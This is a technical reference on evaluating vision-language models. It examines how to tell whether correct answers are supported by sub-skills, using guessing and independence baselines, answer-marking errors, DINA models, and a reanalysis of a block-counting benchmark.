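Selvaraju and colleagues raised the second argument themselves, noting that a model might detect a banana's color but not connect it with the word "yellow". They still count this as a failure of perception because such benchmarks are meant to test whether models can answer questions in ordinary language. That is reasonable if the aim is to rate the model for users, who can't benefit from a color it can't name. But the model may still have used the color to judge ripeness, so the failure is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer about ripeness.

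Tests of grammar show that the form of a question can affect the result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank, who asked language models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also directly measured the probability that the models assigned to each sentence. The direct measurement often gave better results, because it doesn't require a model to make explicit judgments about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a test of whether models understand other people's false beliefs. A model that can't reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer.

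A controlled example with images comes from Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*. His benchmark, VLM-Fix, shows the final position in one of four board games, such as tic-tac-toe, and asks who won or lost. Half of the prompts use the usual rule and half reverse it, so that three in a row loses. The boards are the same in both cases. Alam then changed the wording, for example by replacing "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM". These are the averages for 14 models, where guessing would get 50%:

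| Wording | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Made-up words | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Made-up words, defined as a favorable and an unfavorable outcome | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Direct question about the board, such as who has three in a row | 71.0% | 68.8% |

With the made-up words, models did almost as well under the reversed rule as under the usual one. When Alam added that "KAP" meant a favorable outcome, most of the gap came back. So the models could read the boards better than their answers about winners suggested, but the idea of winning seems to have led them to apply the familiar rule. A tester who used only the wording about winners might have blamed their vision. Their vision was also weak, since they got only about 70% right when asked directly about the board.

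The block-counting test has a similar problem. Its sub-task on hidden blocks asks for the number of visible blocks that rest directly on a hidden one. If two hidden blocks are stacked under one visible block, the expected answer is one. A model that took the question in its more familiar sense, as asking how many blocks are hidden, and correctly answered "two" would fail. Rim and colleagues report that the expected answer is lower than the actual number of hidden blocks in 17.9% of the pictures.

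### When the marker is wrong

Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is shown a photograph of a jet on a runway and asked which airline it belongs to. The model answers "Air France", but the program marks it wrong because the answer key has "Airfrance".

Ye and colleagues collected 37,033 answers from six models that the official marking on six benchmarks had counted as wrong. They gave another language model the question, the answer key and the model's answer, but not the image, and asked whether that answer was acceptable. It accepted 31.5% of them. A second judge model accepted 33.7%. Human reviewers checked 570 cases and agreed with 97.6% of the first judge's acceptances.

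The share varied widely with the type of question. These are the ranges for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Marked errors that were acceptable |
|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 7–9% |
| ChartQA, questions written by people | 7–14% |
| ChartQA, questions written by a machine | 0–4% |

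On the benchmarks at the top of the table, this could greatly inflate the number of unsupported correct answers. In the invented example, model B got the sub-task wrong on 180 of the 600 target questions it answered correctly. If 40% of those sub-answers were acceptable, 72 more would count as correct, and the model's relation integrity would rise from 70% to 82%.

The machine-written chart questions mostly have numbers as answers, and the marking was almost always right about those, so bad marking is a poor explanation for failed block counts. But across all the benchmarks, the judge accepted 21% of the answers that had been marked wrong on questions with a number, a date or yes/no as the answer. One model gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." and was marked wrong because the key had only "May 3, 2006". Designers can avoid most of these marking errors with yes/no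 sub-questions, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but then a model can get many of them right by guessing.

Ye and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing the task, for example from "Give a short exact answer only" to "Provide a brief, exact answer". On average, a rewording changed whether Gemma3's answer counted as correct on 29% of the infographic questions and 3% of the machine-written chart questions. Their experiment doesn't separate changes in what the model understood from changes in how it phrased the answer. Either way, when a sub-question is asked in only one wording, a model may pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to the skill.

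### Seeing the evidence and not using it

A model may also detect a relevant detail and then give an answer that doesn't reflect it. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about 457 photographs, each showing several cars or other objects that the question could refer to. They counted a response as correct if it covered all the candidates or asked which one the user meant. The models picked a single answer at least 95.8% of the time.

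The models did better when the prompt asked them to list the candidates first, getting between 15% and 89% correct. But many responses listed several cars of different colors and still gave one color as the answer. Marking the candidates in the picture barely helped four of the five models, which stayed below 10%. Those four reached 87–91% when the prompt also told them to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide. The fifth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had already reached 76% with the marks alone, so its errors came mostly from not seeing the candidates clearly.

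This study's cases differ from unsupported correct answers because the final answer is wrong. The study is still relevant to the fourth view because designers use questions like "What color is the car?" as sub-questions, and a model can fail that question even after correctly listing every car's color.

It is less clear that the models were reasoning badly. A person who hears a question about "the car" may describe the most prominent one. The added instructions may have worked partly because they told the models they could list several answers or ask for clarification. If so, the models had misunderstood what the researchers wanted, which isn't a missing visual skill either.

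### Asking in more than one way

Asking for the same fact in different words and formats would test the second argument. If a model fails one version but passes the others, the failed version was probably a bad measure. If it fails all of them, as Nim did with both speech and signs, a missing skill becomes more likely.

Rim and colleagues asked their block questions in more than one format. In one, respondents typed a number, and in another they chose among five pictures, where the wrong options showed typical mistakes such as merging two neighboring blocks. The multiple-choice scores below are adjusted so that guessing scores zero, but the typed scores are not.

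| | Visible blocks, typed | Visible blocks, multiple choice | Hidden blocks, typed | Hidden blocks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 99.3% | 79.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 51.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.7% | 32.6% | 43.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.2% | 8.0% | 49.2% | −2.0% |

People almost never chose the wrong picture of the visible blocks, so most of their typed errors were probably slips in counting or doubts about what counts as visible. Claude and Gemini also did better with pictures, which suggests they could see more than their typed answers showed. But they still did far worse than people, so the format explains only part of their failure. All three models did much worse on hidden blocks in multiple choice. Testers who each used a different format could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which skill Claude lacks.

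The format can affect the target too. With five options, every model was at chance on the total number of blocks, although some had beaten chance with three or four. In an extreme case, the researchers fine-tuned a model to give only totals, and it usually repeated the total when asked a sub-question, so its wrong replies are weak evidence about what it could see.

Wording explains only some of the models' failures. Alam also tested 14 models on pictures of animals with an altered number of legs, and they counted the legs correctly only 3.6% of the time. He then turned the pictures upside down and asked the models to count "ITEMs", with each visible leg as one item, so that neither the picture nor the wording would suggest the usual number. Accuracy rose to 22.2%, so the original test had understated the models' ability, but they still failed on most of the pictures.

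Testers also have to apply the same leniency to every item. If a model gets three attempts at each sub-question and needs only one success, it will pass more often by luck. A fairer check is to choose the better wording on one set of pictures and measure lift on another. If the old wording was the problem and the target question needs the skill, correct sub-answers should coincide with correct target answers more often than before. If the model passes the new sub-question but the lift stays near zero, it has the skill but may be answering the target question another way.

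## How much of the mismatch would guessing and noise produce?

Some unsupported correct answers would occur even if no model took a shortcut and no question gave away its answer. A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question may guess right, and a model that has a skill may still fail the sub-question that tests it. The number of mismatches these two causes would produce is a baseline for judging all four views.

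### Correcting for guesses

If a model picks at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share it really knows is

```
adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)
```

Suppose a model scores 40% on questions with four options. Its adjusted accuracy is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 20%. Out of 100 questions, it solved 20 and guessed on the other 80. A quarter of those guesses, or 20, were right, so half of its 40 correct answers were lucky guesses.

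With more answer options, fewer correct answers are lucky guesses. *Video-MME-v2* has eight options per question, so on the same assumption, guessing would account for only about 7% of Gemini-3-Pro's correct answers. It would still account for about 45% of the correct answers from LLaVA-Video-7B, which got 24.0% right.

Guessing also produces a predictable number of unsupported correct answers. In a hypothetical test of 100 pictures, each picture has a target task and a sub-task, both with four options. The model gets both tasks right without guessing on 20 pictures, and it guesses at both tasks on the other 80.

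| | Sub-task right | Sub-task wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 25 | 15 |
| Target wrong | 15 | 45 |

Of the model's 40 correct target answers, 15 are unsupported, although it took no shortcuts and never solved the target without the sub-skill. The right-hand column shows the sign of pure guessing. When the model gets the sub-task wrong, it gets the target right 15 times out of 60, exactly the chance rate of 25%.

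In a test by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 27 of the 30 picture puzzles it had described wrongly, far too many to explain by blind guessing. The role of guessing is less clear for Pythia, which got the main question right in 61% of the pairs where it missed the sub-question, because many of those questions were yes/no. In a test by Selvaraju and colleagues, people who saw neither the photograph nor the sub-questions got 58% of the yes/no questions right.

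The formula is only a rough guide because models rarely guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that combine a text, an image and a sound clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.4% right with answer options, which the formula lowers only to about 87%. Without the options, it got 18.4%, while people fell only from 95.1% to 88.4%. Marking explains some of the drop, since one of the two judge models accepted almost twice as many of Gemini's answers as the other. But the options must have helped Gemini much more than the formula allows for.

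The formula can also overcorrect for guessing. On RAVEN-Bench, six models averaged 43.5% with four options, or about 25% after adjustment. When Hu and colleagues asked for short answers instead, the models averaged 34.8%, though the wording and marking also changed.

### Slips on the sub-questions

A model with the right skills will sometimes miss a sub-question by accident. Suppose it gets each one right 95% of the time, and its misses are independent. If a single miss makes a correct target answer count as unsupported, 5% of the model's correct answers will be unsupported with one sub-question per target, 14% with three, and 43% with eleven. Gandhi and colleagues' video questions averaged more than eleven sub-questions each.

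In TRIAD, Kang and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once with an instruction to reason first. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 12% of the questions, although its accuracy changed by less than a point. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 changed its answer on 31%, and its accuracy changed by half a point. The questions a model misses therefore depend partly on the prompt, and the same applies to sub-questions asked only once.

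### What unrelated questions would produce

If success on the two questions were unrelated, relation integrity would equal sub-task accuracy, and about 33% of Pythia's answers would be inconsistent. The actual figure was 28%. With the same two accuracies and as much overlap as possible between the correct answers, only about 3% would have been inconsistent.

The 28% therefore mostly reflects how many sub-questions Pythia got wrong overall, and it can't be read as a count of shortcuts. People who hold the first view can fairly reply that the weak relationship is what worries them, because a system that judged ripeness by color should do much better than this. But sub-questions that aren't needed to answer the target question, like the one about the length of the grass around the giraffe, would also be likely to produce a weak relationship.

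Pythia also missed every linked sub-question for about 9% of its correct answers. If its misses were independent, it would miss three sub-questions together only about 3% of the time. But some questions had fewer than three sub-questions, and the workers often asked almost the same thing twice. Three of the four sub-questions in the giraffe example are about the fence, so a single misreading could produce several misses.

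The baseline also affects how to interpret an improvement. Selvaraju and colleagues trained Pythia further on sub-questions, both in the ordinary way and with SQuINT, their method for correcting such mismatches. They report that SQuINT made Pythia about five points more consistent.

| | Integrity if unrelated | Actual integrity | Difference (points) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 67.5% | 71.7% | 4.3 | 13.6 |
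| With ordinary extra training | 72.6% | 76.2% | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| With SQuINT | 73.2% | 76.8% | 3.6 | 12.9 |

The first column is each system's accuracy on the sub-questions. It rose more than integrity did, and the lift fell slightly, so the systems got better at sub-questions, but those answers were no more closely linked to the main answers. This fits the researchers' own check on a balanced set of sub-questions, where a habit of giving common answers doesn't help. Integrity on that set was 75.7% before SQuINT and 75.8% after it.

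### Recalculating the group scores

The same reasoning applies to the squared group score in Video-MME-v2. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each of four questions right, and its answers are independent. The number it gets right, N, has an average of 4p and a variance of 4p(1 − p). The average of N² is the variance plus the square of the average, so

```
average of N²      = 4p(1 − p) + 16p²
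average of (N/4)²  = p² + p(1 − p)/4
```

The benchmark's authors don't make this comparison. The predictions below are a new calculation that uses each model's published average accuracy as p.

| | Average accuracy | Predicted group score | Reported score, consistency groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
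| Qwen3.5-397B, 512 frames | 55.9% | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5, 50 frames | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

All the reported scores are within two points of the prediction. Independent answers would produce almost the same drop from accuracy to group score, so the drop alone is not evidence of inconsistency. Gemini-3-Pro's group score could have been anywhere from about 45, if its correct answers were spread as evenly as possible over the groups, to 66, if every group were either all right or all wrong.

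The comparison is approximate because the formula needs accuracy on the consistency groups alone, while the published accuracy also covers the chains. If Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the consistency groups were one point higher, its predicted score would rise by about 1.2. Videos also differ in difficulty, so right answers should cluster in the easier groups and push the real scores above the predicted ones. The stronger models score only slightly above their predictions.

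The benchmark's "robustness ratio", the group score divided by average accuracy, has the same weakness. If answers were independent, the ratio would be 0.25 + 0.75p, so a more accurate model would look more robust. The formula gives 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 43% for LLaVA-Video-7B. The published ratios, which also include the chains, are 75% and 40%.

Independence between a model's answers in a group isn't necessarily a failing. The questions differ in what they ask and in how much of the video they cover, so a model might well get some right and others wrong. The experts' score also matches the formula, although at 95% accuracy it had little room to differ. A defender of group scores might still argue that a model that can count should get all four counting questions about a video right, and one that can't should get most of them wrong.

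Squaring reduces the reward for guessing. A model that guessed at every question would get 12.5% on ordinary accuracy but only about 4.3 on the squared score. On RAVEN-Bench, which has four options per question and eight questions per consistency group, Hu and colleagues' random guesser scored 24.8 on accuracy and 10.4 on the group score. LLaVA-Video-7B scored five points higher than the guesser on accuracy but had a lower group score of 8.4.

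### Larger groups in TRIAD

TRIAD uses a stricter rule and counts a group of questions only if every answer in it is right. Its 327 questions form 86 groups, each built around one scene. Within a group, the annotators changed the text, the image or the sound so that the correct answer changed too. In one example, a colleague says "Sure, that was a really helpful suggestion", and the tone of voice shows whether the speaker is grateful or sarcastic.

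Kang and colleagues found that as groups of questions got larger, accuracy on single questions hardly changed, but the share of groups with every answer right fell from 51.8% to 8.9%. They conclude that the models fail to apply the same rule consistently across a scene. Independent answers would produce a similar fall, because a model that answers each question correctly with probability p gets all k questions in a group right with probability p^k.

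| Questions in the group | Accuracy on single questions | Groups all right, reported | Predicted from the average accuracy | Predicted model by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.5% | 51.8% | 49.7% | about 51% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 38.7% | 34.4% | about 38% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 27.3% | 23.5% | about 28% |
| 8 | 68.0% | 8.9% | 4.6% | about 9% |

The reported figures are averages over 14 models, and raising their average accuracy to a power gives too low a prediction. Two models with 70% accuracy would each get about 6% of the eight-question groups entirely right. If one had 90% accuracy and the other 50%, they would get 43% and 0.4%, an average of 22%. The last column therefore starts from each model's own overall accuracy, scaled to match the average for that group size, and its predictions leave almost nothing to attribute to inconsistency.

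A model that ignored the altered cue would give the same answer throughout a group and get at most one question right. If this happened often, the model would get fewer groups entirely right than predicted, unless the easier scenes offset the effect.

However, the published numbers conflict. The figures by group size imply that the models got 33% of all groups right on average, but the main results give 43%. If the main results are right, the models did better than the 35% that independent answers would give, so they were more consistent than the baseline rather than less.

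Kang and colleagues also stress that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, trails people by 4.7 points on single questions but by 20.4 on groups. If answers were independent, the single-question accuracies would predict group scores of about 69% for Gemini and 83% for people, so the gap would still grow to 14 points. People scored 91.6% on groups, which suggests that their mistakes were concentrated in a few scenes. That may be a real advantage over the models, but the people answered only a sample of 100 questions, and some of their groups may have been incomplete.

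### Separating luck from a real connection

A relationship above the independence baseline may only reflect how hard the pictures are. Suppose half the pictures are easy, and every model has a 90% chance on both the target and the sub-task. The other half are hard, and both chances are 30%. Within each half, the two answers are unrelated. Yet across all the pictures, target accuracy is 75% when the sub-task is right and 37.5% when it is wrong, which looks like a large benefit from getting the sub-task right.

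Comparing several models or people on the same picture controls for the picture's difficulty. If those who got the sub-task right also did better on the target, they might just be better at everything, so the comparison also has to allow for each respondent's general ability. Rim and colleagues made such a comparison for block counting.

Asking the same question several times helps identify lucky guesses, since five independent guesses among four options are all correct only about once in a thousand tries. Kang and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words, so their data don't show whether the model was confident in an answer or only narrowly preferred it. But repetition doesn't expose a fixed habit, because a model that answers "2" whenever it can't count will answer "2" every time. Reordering the answer options, as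 MMBench does, exposes only a preference for a certain position in the list.

Small samples need confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 5 on the picture puzzles, the measured lift is about one point, but its confidence interval runs from −7 to +17 points because the model described only 30 puzzles wrongly. Answers to questions about the same video or scene also tend to be right or wrong together, so treating each as independent evidence can make the interval too narrow. Hu and colleagues' scoring program therefore estimates its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, each with all twelve of its questions.

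Kang and colleagues also draw whole groups. They say that differences of three points or more between models are statistically significant, but this seems optimistic because three points is fewer than three of their 86 groups. The interval around Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71.2% extends about ten points in each direction, and the figure for eight-question groups is based on only ten groups.

### A model from educational testing

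Teachers have a related problem when a student gets the right answer without having learned the method. One statistical model for it is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It starts from a table, called the Q-matrix, that lists which skills each question requires. A respondent either has or lacks each skill, and the chance of a right answer is

```
P(right) = 1 − s   if the respondent has every required skill
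P(right) = g       if at least one required skill is missing
```

Each question has its own slip rate, s, and its own g, usually called the guessing rate. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, define g as the probability of a correct answer when some required skills are missing. It therefore includes success through luck, a clue in the question or another method. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) notes that researchers usually require 1 − s to be greater than g, so that having the skills always raises the chance of a correct answer.

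Answering a question about the total number of blocks requires two skills, counting the visible blocks and working out how many are hidden. Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.3, and 50 of 100 models have both skills.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 models with both skills | 45 | 5 |
| 50 models missing at least one | 15 | 35 |

Of the 60 correct answers, 15 come from models that lack a required skill. If the question has five options, blind guessing would account for 10 of those 15, leaving five unexplained. A g well above 1/k is therefore a reason to inspect a question, though you can't tell from g alone whether the models used a shortcut or a sound method that the designers overlooked.

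Under DINA, a model can also have a skill and still fail the sub-question that tests it. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a model can count visible blocks, and the sub-question has a slip rate of s = 0.1 and a guess rate of g = 0.2. The tester should still be 53% sure after one wrong answer (0.09 ÷ 0.17), but only about 12% sure after a second wrong answer on another picture. The fourth view is therefore right that a single miss by a generally reliable model is weak evidence that the skill is missing, but repeated misses are much stronger evidence.

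In practice, researchers have to estimate s, g and the skills together from many respondents' answers. Liu and colleagues did this with the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 hard mathematics problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, which allows about 268 million combinations of skills, and used the models' answers to revise the Q-matrix. If many models solve a problem without a listed skill, the procedure may remove that skill from the problem's list, which would make unsupported successes harder to find.

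The results depend on an accurate Q-matrix. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), a study of physics tests, warns that a badly specified one can produce wrong diagnoses of students. If a listed skill isn't needed, respondents who lack it will still succeed, and g will be too high. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the skills for 9,523 text questions and merged the skills into 100. Three annotators checked 780 question-skill pairs, and the majority agreed that the skill was required in 83.6% of them.

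Published uses of DINA on linked questions about images are hard to find. The closest work on multimodal models is by Uebayashi and colleagues, who use item response theory. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) takes a similar approach but also ties the estimates for each question to its structure. Uebayashi and colleagues' formula adds abilities together, so a strong text ability can make up for a weak image ability. DINA doesn't allow this, which makes it better suited to estimating how often models succeed without a skill they are supposed to need.

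DINA treats each skill as either present or absent, which fits vision poorly. An AI model may count the visible blocks correctly in a tidy stack and fail in a cluttered one, and DINA would have to classify one of those answers as a slip or a guess. Partial-mastery models let a respondent have a skill to some degree, but their estimates still describe what an AI model can usually do, not whether it used that skill on a particular picture.

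## Does the answer depend on the sub-skills? The block-counting study

If a model finds the total by counting the visible blocks and adding the hidden ones, it should get the total right more often on pictures where it gets both of those counts right. Testing this requires linked questions about the same pictures, and enough respondents to distinguish a real connection from the effect of some pictures being easier. Separate averages for simple and composite questions, like SpaCE-10's, can't show whether the answers are connected. Rim and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Yale, released a test that uses linked questions in July 2026 and revised the paper in November. They gave the same 3,000 pictures to eight models and a group of people.

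### The pictures and the questions

A program builds each structure by placing objects at random in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid and letting them drop until each one rests on the ground or on another object. Each structure contains only one kind of object: cubes, factory boxes or one of two types of food can. Structures most often have eleven objects, because the models' scores began to differ at about that size in pilot tests.

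The program then deletes any hidden object that isn't holding up a visible one. For example, if a row of three blocks completely hides a single block behind it, the program deletes the single block. The program has the position of every block, so it can calculate all the answers exactly.

There are nine sub-tasks. One asks what kind of object the structure is made of, and Rim and colleagues didn't score it for typed answers. These are the other eight, with the target:

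| Question | Humans | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many separate clusters? | 71.3% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| How many columns? | 63.4% | 26.1% | 14.4% |
| How many layers? | 96.2% | 77.0% | 70.2% |
| How many visible objects? | 76.8% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| How many objects in the top layer? | 96.4% | 21.1% | 44.9% |
| How many visible objects directly support those? | 80.0% | 50.9% | 47.7% |
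| How many visible objects are below them in the same columns? | 83.5% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| How many visible objects rest directly on a hidden one? | 79.9% | 49.2% | 43.6% |
| **Target: how many objects in total?** | 82.1% | 17.7% | 14.8% |

Qwen had the highest total score of the eight models, at 17.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.1%, Kimi K2.5 13.6% and GPT 5.4 8.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored lowest, at 2.1%. Newer versions of several of these models have come out, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

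The models answered each question once, and the prompt told them to give only the value with no explanation. The people were NVIDIA annotators, who worked under better conditions. They did three practice questions with the answers shown, then answered 100 questions of the same type in a row.

The annotators received the questions in batches of one type, which also affects the comparison between people and models. The total and the visible count for a given picture may have come from two different people, so a mismatch could be one person's mistake, whereas a model's two counts always come from the same model.

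### Four relations between the questions

Rim and colleagues specified four relations between these questions, and the relations differ in how firmly one answer depends on another.

| Relation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Top layer → direct support → rest of those columns | built into the wording of the questions |
| Visible + hidden = total | arithmetic |
| Columns and layers → visible count | hypothesis about how people count |
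| Columns and objects below the top layer → hidden count | hypothesis about how people count |

The human answers cast doubt on the first hypothesis. People got the number of columns right less often than the number of visible blocks or the total. When they counted the visible blocks correctly, they still got the columns or the layers wrong about 29% of the time. The typed format may explain some of these errors, since people chose the right picture of the columns 93.6% of the time in the multiple-choice version. Even so, people don't seem to need a correct column count to count the visible blocks.

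The question about direct support refers to the question about the top layer, but Qwen answered the first correctly on 50.9% of pictures and the second on only 21.1%. At least 58% of its correct answers about direct support therefore came with a wrong answer about the top layer.

Yet the two questions usually have the same answer. Each block in the top layer rests on exactly one other block, so three blocks at the top have three blocks directly under them, unless one of those is hidden or the structure has only one layer. A model that can find the three supports can presumably find the three blocks on top of them. Perhaps Qwen's error came from misreading "top-most layer" as the top of every column, rather than from failing to see the blocks.

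The check on the prompts could not have revealed this ambiguity, because it used only structures whose columns are equally tall: a single object, two stacked objects and a 2 × 2 × 2 cube. In these structures, both readings of "top-most layer" give the same number. Rim and colleagues nevertheless took the leading models' success as evidence that the wording was clear.

### Relation integrity

As with Pythia, relation integrity needs a baseline. The figures in brackets, calculated for this report from the published accuracies, are the relation integrity expected if the answers were unrelated.

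| | Top-layer chain | Visible count | Hidden count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1% (88%) | 84.5% (80%) | 78.5% (73%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.7% (35%) | 78.2% (52%) | 47.9% (34%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.5% (46%) | 56.7% (42%) | 34.6% (26%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% (28%) | 48.5% (41%) | 32.5% (25%) |
| GPT 5.4 | 54.3% (35%) | 56.2% (37%) | 28.4% (21%) |

People have the highest integrity in every column, mainly because they get most of the sub-questions right. But their scores are only two to five points above the baseline, which is what unrelated answers would give. The models' scores are low but further above their baselines. The ranking by integrity is therefore mostly a ranking by sub-task accuracy. People's smaller gap above the baseline doesn't show that they rely on the sub-skills less, because their high accuracy leaves less room for a difference and the answers may come from different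 people.

### How many correct totals were unsupported

The most direct measure is the share of correct totals for which the visible or the hidden count was wrong. The paper doesn't state this share, but for people it follows from four published figures:

1. People got the visible count right on 76.8% of pictures.
2. On 87.7% of those, the answer about hidden blocks was right too, so both were right on about 67% of all pictures.
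3. With both right, the total was right 90.6% of the time, which makes 61% of all pictures.
4. The total was right on 82.1% of all pictures, so about 21% had a correct but unsupported total.

About a quarter of the people's correct totals were therefore unsupported. For most of the models, the same method gives a range, because the paper reports only that the leading models got the hidden answer wrong on 23–42% of the pictures where they got the visible count right. Enough other figures are available for Qwen to narrow its range.

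| | Correct totals, share of all pictures | Unsupported, share of correct totals | If the answers were unrelated | Unsupported, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82.1% | about 26% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | about 26% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 43–57% | 88–91% | 6–8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 56–67% | 86–90% | 8–10% |
| GPT 5.4 | 8.3% | 55–66% | 93–95% | 5–6% |

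The third column gives the share expected if getting the total right were unrelated to getting the two counts right. All four models are far below it, so they tend to get the total right on pictures where they also get the other counts right. This comparison doesn't show whether that is because the total depends on those counts or because some pictures are easy for every question.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, got about 63 of the 3,000 totals right but only about 6 of the visible counts, so at least nine in ten of its correct totals were not supported by a correct visible count. Most of those correct totals were probably luck. Luck explains less for the better models. The models were not just repeating a common number, because their combined accuracy was highest on structures of four to eight objects (31.5%) and fell to 1.0% on those with 26 or more. Judging by how the program chooses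 the number of objects, a model that always answered "eleven" might be right about one time in ten.

Rim and colleagues write in the abstract, which they also published on NVIDIA's website, that top models "often succeed at the target task" without succeeding on the sub-tasks, and that this often reveals "shortcut behavior". "Often" is fair for Gemini and GPT as a share of their correct totals, but it is misleading as a share of all pictures, because each of the four models gave a correct but unsupported total on at most a tenth of the pictures and a wrong total on more than four fifths. People gave unsupported totals on about a fifth of the pictures, more than any of these models.

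Rim and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They write there that they test whether answers are consistent with the breakdown into sub-tasks, not whether a respondent "computed the count through it". On that reading, an unsupported total isn't evidence of a shortcut.

### Two models with similar totals

The study's most interesting comparison is between Qwen and Gemini, whose total scores are only three points apart.

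| | Humans | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total right | 82.1% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Total right when both counts are right | 90.6% | 88.9% | 48.0% |
| Errors add up | 69.1% | 64.2% | 18.6% |

The last row is the share of pictures on which the error in the total equals the error in the visible count plus the error in the hidden count. Take the structure with nine visible blocks and two hidden ones, and suppose the model gets the hidden count right:

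| Visible count given | Total given | Error in the counts | Error in the total | Do they add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | 10 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 8 | 11 | −1 | 0 | no |

The third case is the unsupported total described at the start of this reference. It can also pass the test if the errors cancel, as when a model's counts are eight visible blocks, three hidden blocks and eleven in total.

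Rim and colleagues conclude that Qwen comes close to the human method of adding visible and hidden blocks, while Gemini reaches a similar score by "some other route". Even when both of Qwen's counts were wrong, they added up to its total on 46% of the pictures. Qwen often misread the picture, but in the same way each time.

#### Is Qwen adding hidden blocks?

A much simpler method would also do well on this measure. A model that ignored hidden blocks would always report zero hidden blocks and give the number of visible blocks as the total. For the structure of eleven blocks, it would answer nine visible, zero hidden and nine in total. The hidden count and the total would each have an error of −2, so the errors in the visible and hidden counts would add up to the error in the total.

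The errors would add up on about 82% of the pictures, however badly the model counted. The exceptions are the pictures with stacked hidden blocks, where the sub-task undercounts the hidden blocks. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to show how little the measure requires. It got only 4.3% of the totals right, yet its errors added up on 44.7% of the pictures, slightly more than Claude's 43.7%.

Such a model would also do about as well as the leading models on the hidden sub-task. About 48.5% of the pictures in the study's training set contain no hidden block, so if the test pictures are similar, always answering zero would get about that score. Qwen scored 49.2%, Claude 51.4%, GPT 47.4% and Gemini 43.6%. People scored 79.9%, so they clearly weren't just answering zero.

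Qwen's other results fit this explanation fairly well. A model that ignored hidden blocks would get the total right whenever it got both counts right, because no blocks would be hidden in those cases. It would get the total wrong whenever only its visible count was right. Qwen got 88.9% of totals right in the first case and about 23.5% in the second. These results don't prove that Qwen ignores hidden blocks, but its similarity to people may be limited to counting visible blocks.

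#### Is Gemini taking another route?

Gemini's results may be explainable without another route to the total. Like people, the models got fewer totals right as the number of hidden blocks rose, so many of their correct totals were probably on pictures with no hidden blocks. In those pictures the visible count equals the total, so a model that gets the total right and the visible count wrong has given two different answers to effectively the same question. It can't have reached the total by skipping the hidden blocks, because there are none.

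Inconsistent counting would have the same effect. Suppose a model counts the blocks correctly half the time on 30% of the pictures and never on the other 70%, and that it counts afresh for each question. Suppose also that it fails the hidden sub-task on a random quarter of the pictures it can sometimes count.

| | Unsteady counter (invented) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total right | 15% | 14.8% |
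| Visible count right | 15% | 17.7% |
| Total right when both counts are right | 50% | 48.0% |
| Correct totals that were unsupported | 63% | 56–67% |

The invented model has only one way of counting and takes no shortcuts, yet its figures are close to Gemini's. Gemini's results could still come from a different method for totals, or from a mixture of that and unsteady counting. The study asked each question once, but asking Gemini the same question several times would help to distinguish these explanations. If it gave the same total and the same wrong visible count every time, unsteadiness could not be the reason.

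### Controlling for easy pictures and strong respondents

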